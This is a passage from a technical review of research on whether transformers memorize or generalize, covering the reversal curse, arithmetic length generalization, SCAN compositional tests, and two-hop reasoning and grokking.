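$$f(y\mid s,r)=\tfrac12\left(W[s,y]+W[r,y]\right)$$

The proof assumes at least two pairs of entities and fixed attention that weights the entity and the relation equally. Each entity has its own vector. The vector for the reverse relation ("wife") is the negative of the one for the forward relation ("husband"), and the identity relation's vector is all zeros. Most importantly, W is the product of two trained matrices, so its entries, unlike those in the small model, do not change independently.

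Many different tables can fit the same training facts, and gradient descent favors some over others, a tendency that researchers call implicit bias. In this setting, training with small enough steps drives the weights in the direction of a solution to

$$\min_W \tfrac12\lVert W\rVert_*^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(y^{\ast}\mid s,r)-f(y\mid s,r)\ge 1$$

for every training input, with correct answer y\*, and every wrong answer y. The quantity ‖W‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which tends to be small for tables with a simple structure. Ma and colleagues assume that the problem has a single solution, and prove two results about the reversed question, where b is the husband and a his wife:

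$$\text{forward facts only:}\quad f(a\mid b,r_-)-f(a'\mid b,r_-)=0\ \text{ for every other wife } a'$$

$$\text{with identity facts:}\quad f(a\mid b,r_-)-f(y\mid b,r_-)>0\ \text{ for every wrong answer } y$$

So a model trained only on forward facts gives all the wives the same score, and the identity facts break the tie in favor of the right one. A simplified case shows why. Ignore the relations, take one pair, and write g for the reverse entry W[b, a]:

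$$\left\lVert\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\ g&0\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert_*=1+|g|\qquad\qquad \left\lVert\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\ g&1\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert_*=\sqrt{3+g^2+2\,|1-g|}$$

The left-hand table contains only the forward fact, and its norm is smallest when g is 0. The right-hand table has the identity facts on its diagonal. Its norm is 2.24 when g is 0 but only 2 when g is 1, because a table of four equal numbers is simpler than one with three equal numbers and a zero. Gradient descent fills in the reverse entry even though no training example states the reverse fact. In the four-word model, where every entry changes independently, training on the sentence "Bob Bob" would lower the other three scores in Bob's row equally and leave Alice tied with Carol. One-way storage therefore does not hold for every transformer and dataset.

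The results in a real language model were less clean. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 random couples. Sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Using "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with six copies of each forward fact, raised accuracy on reversed questions from zero to about 50%. But if the model has already learned to treat "Alice's husband" as Bob, that sentence is close to practice at the reversed question. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name after "wife of", which led it to answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

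Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. It was almost 100% when each name was a one-token number and about 10% when each name was three tokens long.

### Names and concepts

Wang and Sun (2025) propose in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that names are the main difficulty. They first removed names by representing each entity as a single learned vector. They trained standard transformers with 1 to 18 layers on facts about one group of entities in both directions and about a second group in one direction only, then tested them on the missing directions. The models' mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

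These models were ordinary decoder-only transformers, trained without a special objective or reversed copies of the test facts. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, with each token shared by ten entities, accuracy fell to zero.

They suggest two reasons, both related to what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, the question of how a brain or network joins scattered information into one concept. The first is inconsistency. A transformer builds its representation of a person it reads about in its lower layers and of a person it is about to name in its upper layers, and nothing makes the two match. The second is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another with a similar name. If α and β are the patterns of activity that two names produce in a layer, one training step changes the first person's representation a by

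$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\;-\;\eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The second term comes from the other person, b, and it grows with the overlap between the two patterns.

To deal with inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained the model to predict the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. The model then generalized substantially to reversed facts, although deeper models did worse, and some fell almost to zero when 20 entities shared each token. Adding a memory layer that keeps similar names apart improved the results a lot. The same layer didn't help a standard transformer, which suggests that inconsistency is the first obstacle.

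The designers have to tell the model where each concept appears in the text. The memory layer also relies on every name referring to a different thing, so a person with two names would cause problems. Wang and Sun acknowledge these limitations, and their result is more useful as evidence about the cause of the reversal curse than as a practical fix.

### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might have learned a single symmetric fact, or it might have stored "A to B" and "B to A" separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to find out which by comparing two repairs. The first was masked language modeling, in which a model restores hidden words using the text on both sides. The second trained an autoregressive model to predict a complete sentence after seeing a version with gaps.

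They then repeated the training without ever hiding the source, the entity that comes first in the training sentence. The models could still practice predicting the other parts of the fact, but they never had to work out A from B. Accuracy on reversed questions was:

| Test set | Masked language modeling | Gapped sentence first | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
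| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column suggests that these objectives don't give the model a general grasp of reversal. In the first test set, the training data stated almost 20,000 facts in both directions and 200 in only one, but a model that never had to recover the source of a fact got none of the 200 right in reverse.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also recorded the repaired models' activity just before they answered a forward question and just before they answered its reverse, and found the two patterns far apart. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize the step from a fact to its own reverse. In the autoregressive model, the classifier could not tell that step from a jump to an unrelated fact. They conclude that both repairs store the two directions as separate entries.

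This part of the evidence is weaker than the table. The activity just before "Bob" should differ from the activity just before "Alice" in any model, because the model has to produce a different word. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that a unified fact would at least bring the two patterns closer together than the patterns for unrelated facts. But they averaged the distances over only 20 facts, and acknowledge that their classifier could miss a nonlinear link between the two directions.

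The theory of masked diffusion supports the same conclusion, even though it describes storage as "shared". The two questions share the entry W[B, A], which works whether the blank is on the left or the right of B. The entry W[A, B] is still a different number, and the model learns both because random masking sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. Showing that a model had learned a symmetric fact would require showing that training on one entry changes the other. The identity bridge has this effect in a one-layer model, but no one has yet shown it in a large one.

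### The objective's share and the transformer's

The training objective and the order of the text explain most of the zero scores. In the GLM experiment, changing only the objective raised scores by 74 to 88 percentage points. Next-token prediction on name-first sentences never rewards a model for producing the name from the description, so its failure to do so hardly proves that it can only memorize.

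But the successful objectives reward the missing prediction directly, so they don't fix the failure of meta-learning that Berglund and colleagues described. Standard language models still don't apply the pattern of two-way facts to a new fact stated in one direction. A model that scores 99% after reverse training may simply have stored each fact twice, as one would expect of a system that memorizes.

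Transformers can make the inference. Wang and Sun's models made it for thousands of facts when each entity had its own vector, but they lost the ability completely when entities had two-token names. Name length also mattered in the identity bridge experiments. The most likely cause is therefore the combination of a transformer with an objective that predicts pieces of names, which does little to make the network represent Bob as the same person when he is the answer and when he is the subject of a question.

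## Training on arithmetic: accuracy on longer multiplication

As with invented facts, researchers can generate every arithmetic problem used in training and so know which ones a model has seen. They can also vary the length of the numbers, for example by training a model on three-digit numbers and testing it on five-digit ones.

Dziri and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in 2023. They described each problem as a computation graph, in which every node is a number that the school method uses or produces. For 7 × 49, the steps are:

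- 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6
- 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34
- 34 followed by 3, which makes 343

The longest chain in this graph runs from 9 through 63, 6 and 34 to 343, so its depth is 4. Dividing the number of nodes (nine) by the depth gives an average parallelism of 2.25, a rough measure of how much the method has to handle at once. Longer factors make the graph deeper and wider, and the models' accuracy fell as the graph grew.

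Before any fine-tuning, ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Such scores depend a good deal on the test. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report 43% for GPT-4 on problems of the same size, 13% with four-digit numbers and 5% with five-digit numbers.

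### GPT-3 and 1.8 million products

To test whether more training would help, Dziri and colleagues listed every multiplication problem up to 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits, about 1.8 million, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, holding back 10% for validation and 10% for testing. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of these sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

The model's success within the trained sizes rules out the simplest form of memorization, a table of whole answers, because the test problems were not in the fine-tuning data. But the data did contain very similar problems. For 347 × 682, the model had probably seen about eight of the ten products from 340 × 682 to 349 × 682, and it could have worked out much of the answer by combining results it had seen.

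Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on worked solutions, called scratchpads, that spelled out the digit products and carries for problems up to 3 × 2 digits. The model was again nearly perfect at those sizes and failed on larger problems.

The researchers also trained for much longer, because some networks show "grokking", in which they suddenly start to generalize long after fitting their training data. The answer-only training ran for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, and cost $50,000. The scratchpad training ran for 30,000 steps and cost $40,000. Neither run improved accuracy on larger problems.

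The scratchpad result is less decisive than it looks. In the sample that Dziri and colleagues print, the solution writes out every digit product and carry but then adds the partial products in a single line. With longer factors, that line becomes a long addition whose carries are not written out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) describes a small model that failed at this step. It got the single-digit products right but could not do the addition, which combined up to nine terms at once. Dziri and colleagues tried several formats and kept the best one, and they acknowledge that other ways of writing out the steps might work better.

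### Correct answers and familiar steps

Because failure on large problems doesn't show how a model solved the small ones, Dziri and colleagues counted how often each step in a model's written solution, together with everything that led up to it, appeared in the training data. The counts were significantly higher for problems the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model matches patterns instead of reasoning, though they describe the finding as a correlation.

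The comparison is flawed because the count covers steps that the model itself wrote, while the training solutions contain only correct arithmetic. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 56, that piece cannot occur in the training data, so its count is zero. Wrong answers are more likely to contain such steps, so their pieces would look unfamiliar even if the model had learned the school method and made occasional mistakes. A cleaner test would remove chosen pieces from the training data and check whether the model then fails on problems that need them.

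Dziri and colleagues also point out that on 4 × 2 problems, a size absent from the scratchpad training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the written steps. They suggest that the model had often seen the products during pretraining, but not the steps.

The model may have recalled these answers from memory, but ordinary text is unlikely to contain most of the 810,000 products of a four-digit and a two-digit number. It may instead have worked out part of the answer inside the network and ignored its written steps. The 82.3% is also a share of what was probably a small number of correct answers, since the model mostly failed at sizes it had not trained on. Any value outside the reference graph also counts as an error, even if it is only a harmless extra step. The figure is good evidence that the written steps often didn't produce the answer, but weak evidence that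 the model recalled it from memory.

The errors offer evidence both for and against memorization. Dziri and colleagues distinguished steps that the model calculated wrongly from steps where it applied the right operation to a wrong number from an earlier step. The second kind was usually more common. They concluded that the models may have memorized single steps but could not combine them, and they argued mathematically that errors compound as problems grow. But a pupil who makes one mistake and then continues correctly produces the same pattern, and we wouldn't normally call that rote learning.

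### Digits that a model can guess

A model can get part of a product right without multiplying. To predict which parts, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain, which measures how much some input digits X reduce the uncertainty about an output digit Y:

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y,X)=\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

H(Y), the entropy of Y, measures how uncertain the digit is before X is known, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. The result is 0 if X gives no information about Y and 1 if X determines Y.

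Take the last digit of a product. If one factor ends in 5, the product can only end in 0 or 5, but if it ends in 3, all ten digits remain possible. On average, the last digit of one factor gives a gain of 0.223. The last digits of both factors together give a gain of 1. For two four-digit numbers, whose product has eight digits if one counts a possible leading zero, the most useful pairs of input digits are:

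| Digit of the product | Most useful pair of input digits | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | Both first digits | 0.793 |
| Second | Both first digits | 0.088 |
| Third to sixth | Any pair | 0.01 at most |
| Seventh | Both last digits | 0.101 |
| Eighth | Both last digits | 1.000 |

Simple correlations therefore make the digits at both ends of the answer easy for a model to learn, but give almost no help with the middle ones. The models' partly correct answers fitted this prediction. Bai and colleagues' small model, which never learned four of the middle digits, roughly fitted it too.

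High accuracy on the first and last digits doesn't prove that a model is using shortcuts. For the last digit, the shortcut and the school method are the same calculation. The middle columns contain the most digit products, so a model that followed the school method but made occasional errors would also get the middle digits wrong most often. The order in which a model learns the digits is better evidence, because it can show whether the model builds up the answer the way the school method does.

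### The order in which models learn the digits

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, tracked the order in which a transformer with six layers and about 10 million weights learned the digits of an answer. They trained it on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000. The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, which is the reverse of the school method of starting with the units and carrying leftwards. When they trained it to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, it learned the digits from both ends towards the middle.

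Their explanation uses mutual information, the numerator of the formula above. On its own, the first digit of an addend gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum, since larger addends make larger sums. It gives none about the hundreds digit, because the other three addends make every value of that digit equally likely. Once the model can determine the carry from the hundreds column into the thousands, the same first digit also gives information about the hundreds digit. Learning each digit therefore makes the next one down easier to learn.

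Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. After hundreds of thousands of steps, the model was still mostly guessing at the lower digits. The random digits might have disrupted training in general, so they also trained with correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the training error. The error rate on the three lower digits stayed at about 90%, the same as random guessing. The units digit of a sum doesn't depend on the thousands digit, so a learner that followed the school method would have learned it anyway.

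Larger models, including a pretrained one with a billion weights, learned the digits of a sum in the same order. Scratchpads changed the order but didn't make it match the human order.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer trained to add two five-digit numbers learned the units digit much faster than the others. They concluded that transformers learn somewhat as people do. In multiplication by a single digit, their model learned the first and last digits fastest, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues. The addition results may differ because of the number of addends, since the units digit depends on 100 combinations of digits when there are two numbers and 10,000 when there are four. If so, the "counterintuitive" order is due to the task as much as to transformers.

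An unusual order of learning also doesn't show that the finished model memorizes. There are a trillion ways to choose four numbers below 1,000, so a model that learns to add them from a million examples cannot be looking up whole sums. Zhao and colleagues do show that partly learned skills can interfere with each other. A model they trained to sort numbers sometimes swapped digits between them, such as turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. These mixing errors occurred in 6.63% of cases when two digit positions implied opposite orders, and in 3.61% when they agreed.

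Zhao and colleagues looked for something similar in ten open language models by adding clauses to school word problems, which gave the models more numbers to add. All ten were less accurate on the longer problems, and they often left out a number or counted it twice. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the large models work like the small ones in their study.

### Notation and position

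Dziri and colleagues used ordinary notation, while many later experiments, like those of Bai and colleagues, write the digits in reverse order, units first. Reversing the digits is not enough for multiplication. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights, on 808,000 reversed 4 × 4 problems. It got 29% of new problems of that size right. When trained and tested on 5 × 5 problems, it got 1% right. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, reversing the answer even slowed learning.

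In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found that a smaller change of format had a much larger effect. They trained small transformers on 4 × 4-digit multiplication without written steps, and putting a space between the digits raised accuracy from 1% to 89%. Almost all the remaining errors were off by one.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, changed how the model represents position. A transformer usually receives a vector for each token's place in the whole text, so it has to learn which digits of two numbers belong in the same column. Their "Abacus" embeddings give all units digits one vector, all tens digits another, and so on. During training, the numbering starts at a random point between 1 and 100, so even training on short numbers also trains the vectors the model will need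 for the hundredth digit.

"Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings" describes models trained on 20 million additions of reversed numbers with up to 20 digits. On longer numbers, up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when the model also fed the input into later layers and applied the same layers repeatedly, which lets a network reuse a step it has learned. A model that adds 100-digit numbers after training on 20-digit ones has learned an algorithm in a fairly strong sense.

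The results for multiplication are more limited. McLeish and colleagues trained on factors of up to 15 digits and report nearly perfect accuracy, but only within that range. Even so, the range contains far too many products to memorize as a table. There are about 8 × 10²⁹ pairs of 15-digit numbers, and the model was trained on 20 million examples.

### Written steps that disappear

Deng and colleagues kept the ordinary network and changed the course of training. In implicit chain of thought, the model first learns to write out the steps of a multiplication. The trainers then remove the steps a little at a time, until the model has to give the answer directly. For 12 × 34, with all digits reversed, the steps are "8 4 + 0 6 3" (48 + 360) and the answer is "8 0 4" (408). Training first removes the 8, then the 4, then the plus sign. If x is the problem, y the answer, z₁ to z_m the tokens of the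 written steps and s the number removed so far, the training error is

$$-\log P_\theta(y,\,z_{s+1},\dots,z_m \mid x)$$

Each removal is small, so the network only has to take over a little of the computation at a time. Removing the tokens twice as fast worked less well.

Deng and colleagues trained a separate model for each problem size on 808,000 problems and tested it on 1,000 new ones of the same size. The table also gives GPT-4's scores when they showed it five worked examples.

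| Model and method | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, answer only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, written steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

By the end of training, the third model gets the same input as the first and writes only the answer, so the difference between them must come from what training led their weights to do. The third model also can't have stored the answers, since the 808,000 training problems are only 1% of all 4 × 4 products and a tiny fraction of the 9 × 9 ones.

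*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had used a more complicated method, in which one network learns to imitate the internal states of another. With this method, GPT-2 Small reached 97% on 4 × 4 problems but only 10% on 5 × 5, while the larger GPT-2 Medium reached 96% on 5 × 5. The paper suggested that the small model might not have enough layers. Removing the steps gradually later brought the same model to 95% on 5 × 5, which showed that it did have enough.

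On 11 × 11 problems, GPT-2 Small still needed some of the written steps. Deng and colleagues tested only problem sizes that were in the training data, so they didn't measure length generalization. Because the models had been shown the method, their success shows that a transformer can hold a multiplication procedure in its weights, but not that it would find one from answers alone. Bai and colleagues gave a small model less help. It learned without written steps when they also trained it to predict the running sum at each place.

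### Length borrowed from another task

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, tested whether training on long problems in one task could help a model solve long problems in another. Their main example was addition with reversed digits. Six-layer transformers trained only on sums of up to 16 digits did badly on longer ones. Cai and colleagues then mixed in related tasks with up to 32 digits, such as subtraction, or adding each column without carrying and marking where the carries fall. The models could then add longer numbers, often up to the length of the related task, although they had never seen a sum that long. Training on multiplying numbers of up to 16 digits by 3, with written steps, had a similar effect on models trained on sums of up to 8 digits.

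Cai and colleagues tested whether the models only needed to get used to long inputs, using a task with the same layout as addition in which the model just copied the first number. The copying task didn't help. The models seem to have reused something about working through columns, which is hard to explain if they had only stored sums.

The effect was unreliable. With the same data, only some of the five random starting points led to good results on long sums, and accuracy fluctuated during training. The effect was strongest when the lengths of the two tasks were within a factor of two of each other.

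Ordinary pretraining also helped. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of SmolLM, a small open language model, on reversed addition, and versions with more pretraining did better on longer sums. Before fine-tuning, the model got almost none of these sums right. A model that fails at a task may therefore already have learned things that will help it generalize after fine-tuning.

### What a failed training run rules out

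To test whether GPT-3 failed because it splits numbers into awkward tokens, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on 90 million products of up to 4 × 4 digits, with one token per digit. It still got three-digit products wrong. The far smaller GPT-2 Small later solved 9 × 9-digit problems with less than a hundredth as many examples, so transformers can learn long multiplication, and neither the size of the network nor the amount of data can have been the main obstacle for GPT-2 XL.

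Failures can also come from how the training data is formatted. Kasliwal's small models averaged 40% accuracy on a mixture of arithmetic problems until he put each problem in a separate block and filled the rest with empty tokens. Accuracy then fell to 1%, because the models could no longer learn anything from 83% of each block. Someone who ran only the second version might have concluded that small transformers can't add.

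A failed run therefore shows only that one model, trained in one way on one format, didn't learn the task, whereas one success is enough to refute a claim that transformers can't learn it. Work since 2023 has refuted the claims that transformers can't multiply long numbers without writing out the steps and that they can't extend arithmetic beyond the lengths in their training data.

These results don't quite refute Dziri and colleagues' observation that models trained on short multiplications fail on longer ones. The long multiplications in the work of McLeish and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues were within the sizes their models had trained on, and the extrapolation to longer numbers was in addition problems. The accuracy of Kasliwal's model fell to 0% on four-digit numbers, which it had not trained on.

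The clearest success at longer multiplication comes from Mamba, a state space model, which reads text into a running memory of fixed size instead of looking back at every token. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a Mamba model trained with up to 20 digits in the first factor stayed accurate up to 1,000 digits, the longest tested. It wrote out its steps and used tools, so some of the computation happened outside its weights. Transformers with the same training generally did worse on longer problems.

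## Training on parts and testing on new combinations

Long multiplication is one test of compositional generalization. Researchers debated whether neural networks could generalize this way long before language models existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In their view, the mind builds thoughts out of symbols that keep their meaning when they change places. The neural networks they criticized had no such symbols, so a network might learn one sentence and still fail on the other.

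A system should understand both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but it isn't expected to infer one from the other, because John may love Mary when she doesn't love him. This differs from the reversal curse, in which a model fails to infer a reversed statement that does follow from the original.

### A language of 13 words

Researchers spent the next three decades testing networks on tasks of this kind, with mixed results. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, made the question easier to settle by inventing a small language called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and the network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

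LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before the action, "thrice" means doing it three times, and "and" means carrying out the first half of the command and then the second. Someone who knows what each word does can carry out any command in the language.

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. These were the standard networks for machine translation at the time. They trained 180 variants and tested them on commands that they had left out of the training data. The best variant in each test scored as follows:

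| Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

The first score stayed surprisingly high with less training data. One of the networks still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. But randomly chosen test commands are seldom very new. Even when only 2% of the commands were used for training, every simple command in the test set, alone or as half of a longer one, also appeared in the training set, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to combine simple commands it had already seen.

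The failure on long commands looks a lot like the one on long multiplications. To test whether the networks failed because they stopped too early, Lake and Baroni forced them to continue until the output had the right length. That raised the best score from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even then, accuracy fell from 96% on commands that need 24 actions to 23% on those that need 48, so early stopping explained a large part of the failure but not all of it.

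The gap between "turn left" and "jump" is the most informative result. The network had seen the action LTURN in many outputs, because commands such as "walk left" also use it, but it had seen JUMP only as the complete answer to "jump". It had never learned that "jump" was the same sort of word as "run". Its internal representation of "run" was close to that of "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 means the same direction), while the closest representation to that of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

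Even the 90% accuracy on "turn left" did not come from applying a rule consistently. In a typical run, one network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understands the first but not the second.

### Is the "jump" test fair?

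Lake and Baroni conceded that their test might give a network too little information, since it had no evidence that "jump" works like "walk". So they retrained the network with a few combined "jump" commands in the data. Accuracy on other "jump" combinations was 38.3% after 8 examples, 77.8% after 16 and 88.4% after 32. The network did generalize from a small number of examples, but a learner that had the rule would have needed at most one.

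*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failures to a particular kind of memorization, in which networks learn biases that "do indeed exist in the training set". In the training data, JUMP never appears next to another action. A network that learns this has learned something true about its data, and it is wrong only because the testers had a different pattern in mind. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to Lake and Baroni, likewise argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

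Lake and Baroni had anticipated part of this, acknowledging that their results could be read as trivial because machine learning generally assumes that test data resemble training data. They answered that people do generalize to unfamiliar cases when a rule covers them, and that the training data contained enough examples to learn the rules. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up study by the same researchers and a colleague avoided the problem of the unfamiliar word by testing only new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". They found more evidence of systematic generalization than before, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

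I think the objection succeeds against the 1.2%, but it leaves the length result and the odd errors on "turn left" standing.

### More structure or more coverage

Lake and Baroni suggested two broad remedies. The first was to train a network on many small languages with similar rules, so that it learns to look for rules. The second was to build more structure into the network. The 2019 paper on syntax and semantics took the second approach. Its network processed the two separately and did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks.

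More data is a third possibility, and early evidence for it was mixed. *-CFQ* (2020) describes experiments on translating questions into a formal language. Larger training sets kept helping, but new combinations remained difficult at every size.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, looked for the conditions under which scale is enough. They built artificial tasks out of interchangeable modules. Each module is a matrix Θₖ, and a recipe z gives the strength of each module in the mixture, with at most K of the M strengths above zero. The task is to compute, for an input x,

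$$f_z(x)=\Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{M} z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Big)$$

where Ω is a fixed matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A plain neural network receives x and a description of z, and has to produce the result for recipes that it has never seen.

There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32, so a network that memorizes each combination quickly runs out of capacity as modules are added. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can handle every combination, to any chosen accuracy, with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. In their experiments, networks found general solutions once the training data covered enough combinations, and the number needed grew more slowly than the total. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, even though they have more capacity to memorize.

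The coverage of the training data mattered as much as its quantity. Every module had to appear in training, and no group of modules could appear only in isolation from the others. If a group does, several rules fit the training data equally well but give different outputs for the missing combinations, so a learner cannot determine from the data which rule is right. SCAN's "jump" test comes close to this, because "jump" appears in training only by itself. Accuracy also fell when some modules appeared rarely, but not when a few were very common.

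The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the general solution. The experiments also used artificial tasks, because nobody knows which combinations a body of real text covers. Redhardt and colleagues cite several studies in which the gap between performance on known parts and on new combinations persisted as large models grew.

### Joining two invented facts

For a language model, the parts can be facts. A two-hop question requires joining two facts through an unstated middle item. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people and cities. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born.

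There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once directly. These examples were meant to teach the models to join facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

All four models learned the separate facts. They could usually combine them when they wrote out the middle step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. Balesni and colleagues also checked the two open models for partial learning, much as Berglund and colleagues had done for reversed facts. Those models gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken at random from another test question.

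The result changed when one of the facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Scala was the favorite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and relied on pretraining for the facts about Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It recalled the real facts correctly only about 65% of the time, so even combining the facts perfectly would not have raised its accuracy much above 65%.

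Llama also did better than chance when both invented facts were in the prompt, or when they had appeared in the same training document. The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning, because if Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, the model can learn to associate Russ directly with Showing.

Llama could combine facts, but whether it did so depended on how it had learned them. It answered the questions about Nadia even though no training text connected her with the creator of Scala, so it must have done more than memorize. But it did not connect Russ with Showing, even though it knew both facts and had seen 450 examples of how to combine such facts, so it could not compose freely.

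Balesni and colleagues suspect that the middle item is the obstacle. The model learns Hay as an answer in one fact and as a subject in the other, and the representation that produces the answer "Hay" may not work for looking up Hay's birthplace. Wang and Sun gave a similar explanation for the reversal curse. This explanation doesn't account for why Scala is different, and the researchers leave that open. Scala may have appeared in both roles so often during pretraining that its two representations came to match.

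### Training far past the plateau

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied the same kind of question in small transformers trained from scratch. Their main experiment had 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. They trained the model on all the single facts and on some of the two-hop facts built from 95% of the single facts. They then tested it on the remaining two-hop facts from that 95%, and on two-hop facts built from the other 5%, which the model had seen only singly.

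After about 14,000 steps, the model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on the first test had never exceeded 9.2%, so it had memorized most of the combinations. When training continued for around 50 times as long, accuracy on the first test rose to nearly 100%, but accuracy on the second stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

The ratio φ of two-hop facts to single facts in training determined the speed of this change. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference. With 20 facts per entity, a φ of 7.2 means that training covered roughly 38% of the possible combinations, and a φ of 18 means about 95%. At a φ of 18, the model reached 96.7% on the first test before it had finished fitting the training data.

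Wang and colleagues explain the switch by counting what each solution has to store. If A is the number of single facts available for combining, then

$$N_{\text{memorize}}=(1+\varphi)A,\qquad N_{\text{rule}}\le 2A$$

A model that memorizes stores all the single facts and all the trained combinations. A model that uses the rule stores the single facts in its lower layers for the first step, and stores those used in the second step again in its upper layers. With 38,000 single facts (A) and 7.2 trained combinations per fact (φ), the memorizing model stores about 312,000 items and the rule-using model at most 76,000. Training penalizes large weights, which in the long run favors the solution that stores less, and a stronger penalty made the model switch to the rule sooner.

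To test whether the model worked in two steps, the researchers replaced its activity at the middle item, in the fifth of eight layers, with activity from a different question. This rarely changed the answer early in training but often did after the long training, so the model had begun to use the middle item.

The need for a second copy also explains why the model scored zero on the second test. If the model never used a fact as a second step, the upper layers have no copy of it, and that is where the model needs it. When Wang and colleagues made the upper and lower halves share weights, the model began to pass the second test too, though much more slowly.

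The result was different for comparison, where the model learned attributes such as age and had to work out which of two entities was younger. It again needed very long training, but then succeeded even with entities whose ages it had seen only as single facts. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the model did both at once in its lower layers and needed only one copy of each fact.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) complicates this account by reporting that transformers with shared weights follow the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of question before and after the late improvement. On this view, the long training fits memorized facts into an existing structure. The paper also reports that a model can improve late without using the two-step circuit, and can have the circuit without improving late.

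### Where the two experiments meet

The invented chains that GPT-4o failed on correspond to the harder of Wang and colleagues' two tests, because the models had seen those facts only separately. A standard small transformer scored zero on that test, which is consistent with GPT-4o's failure.

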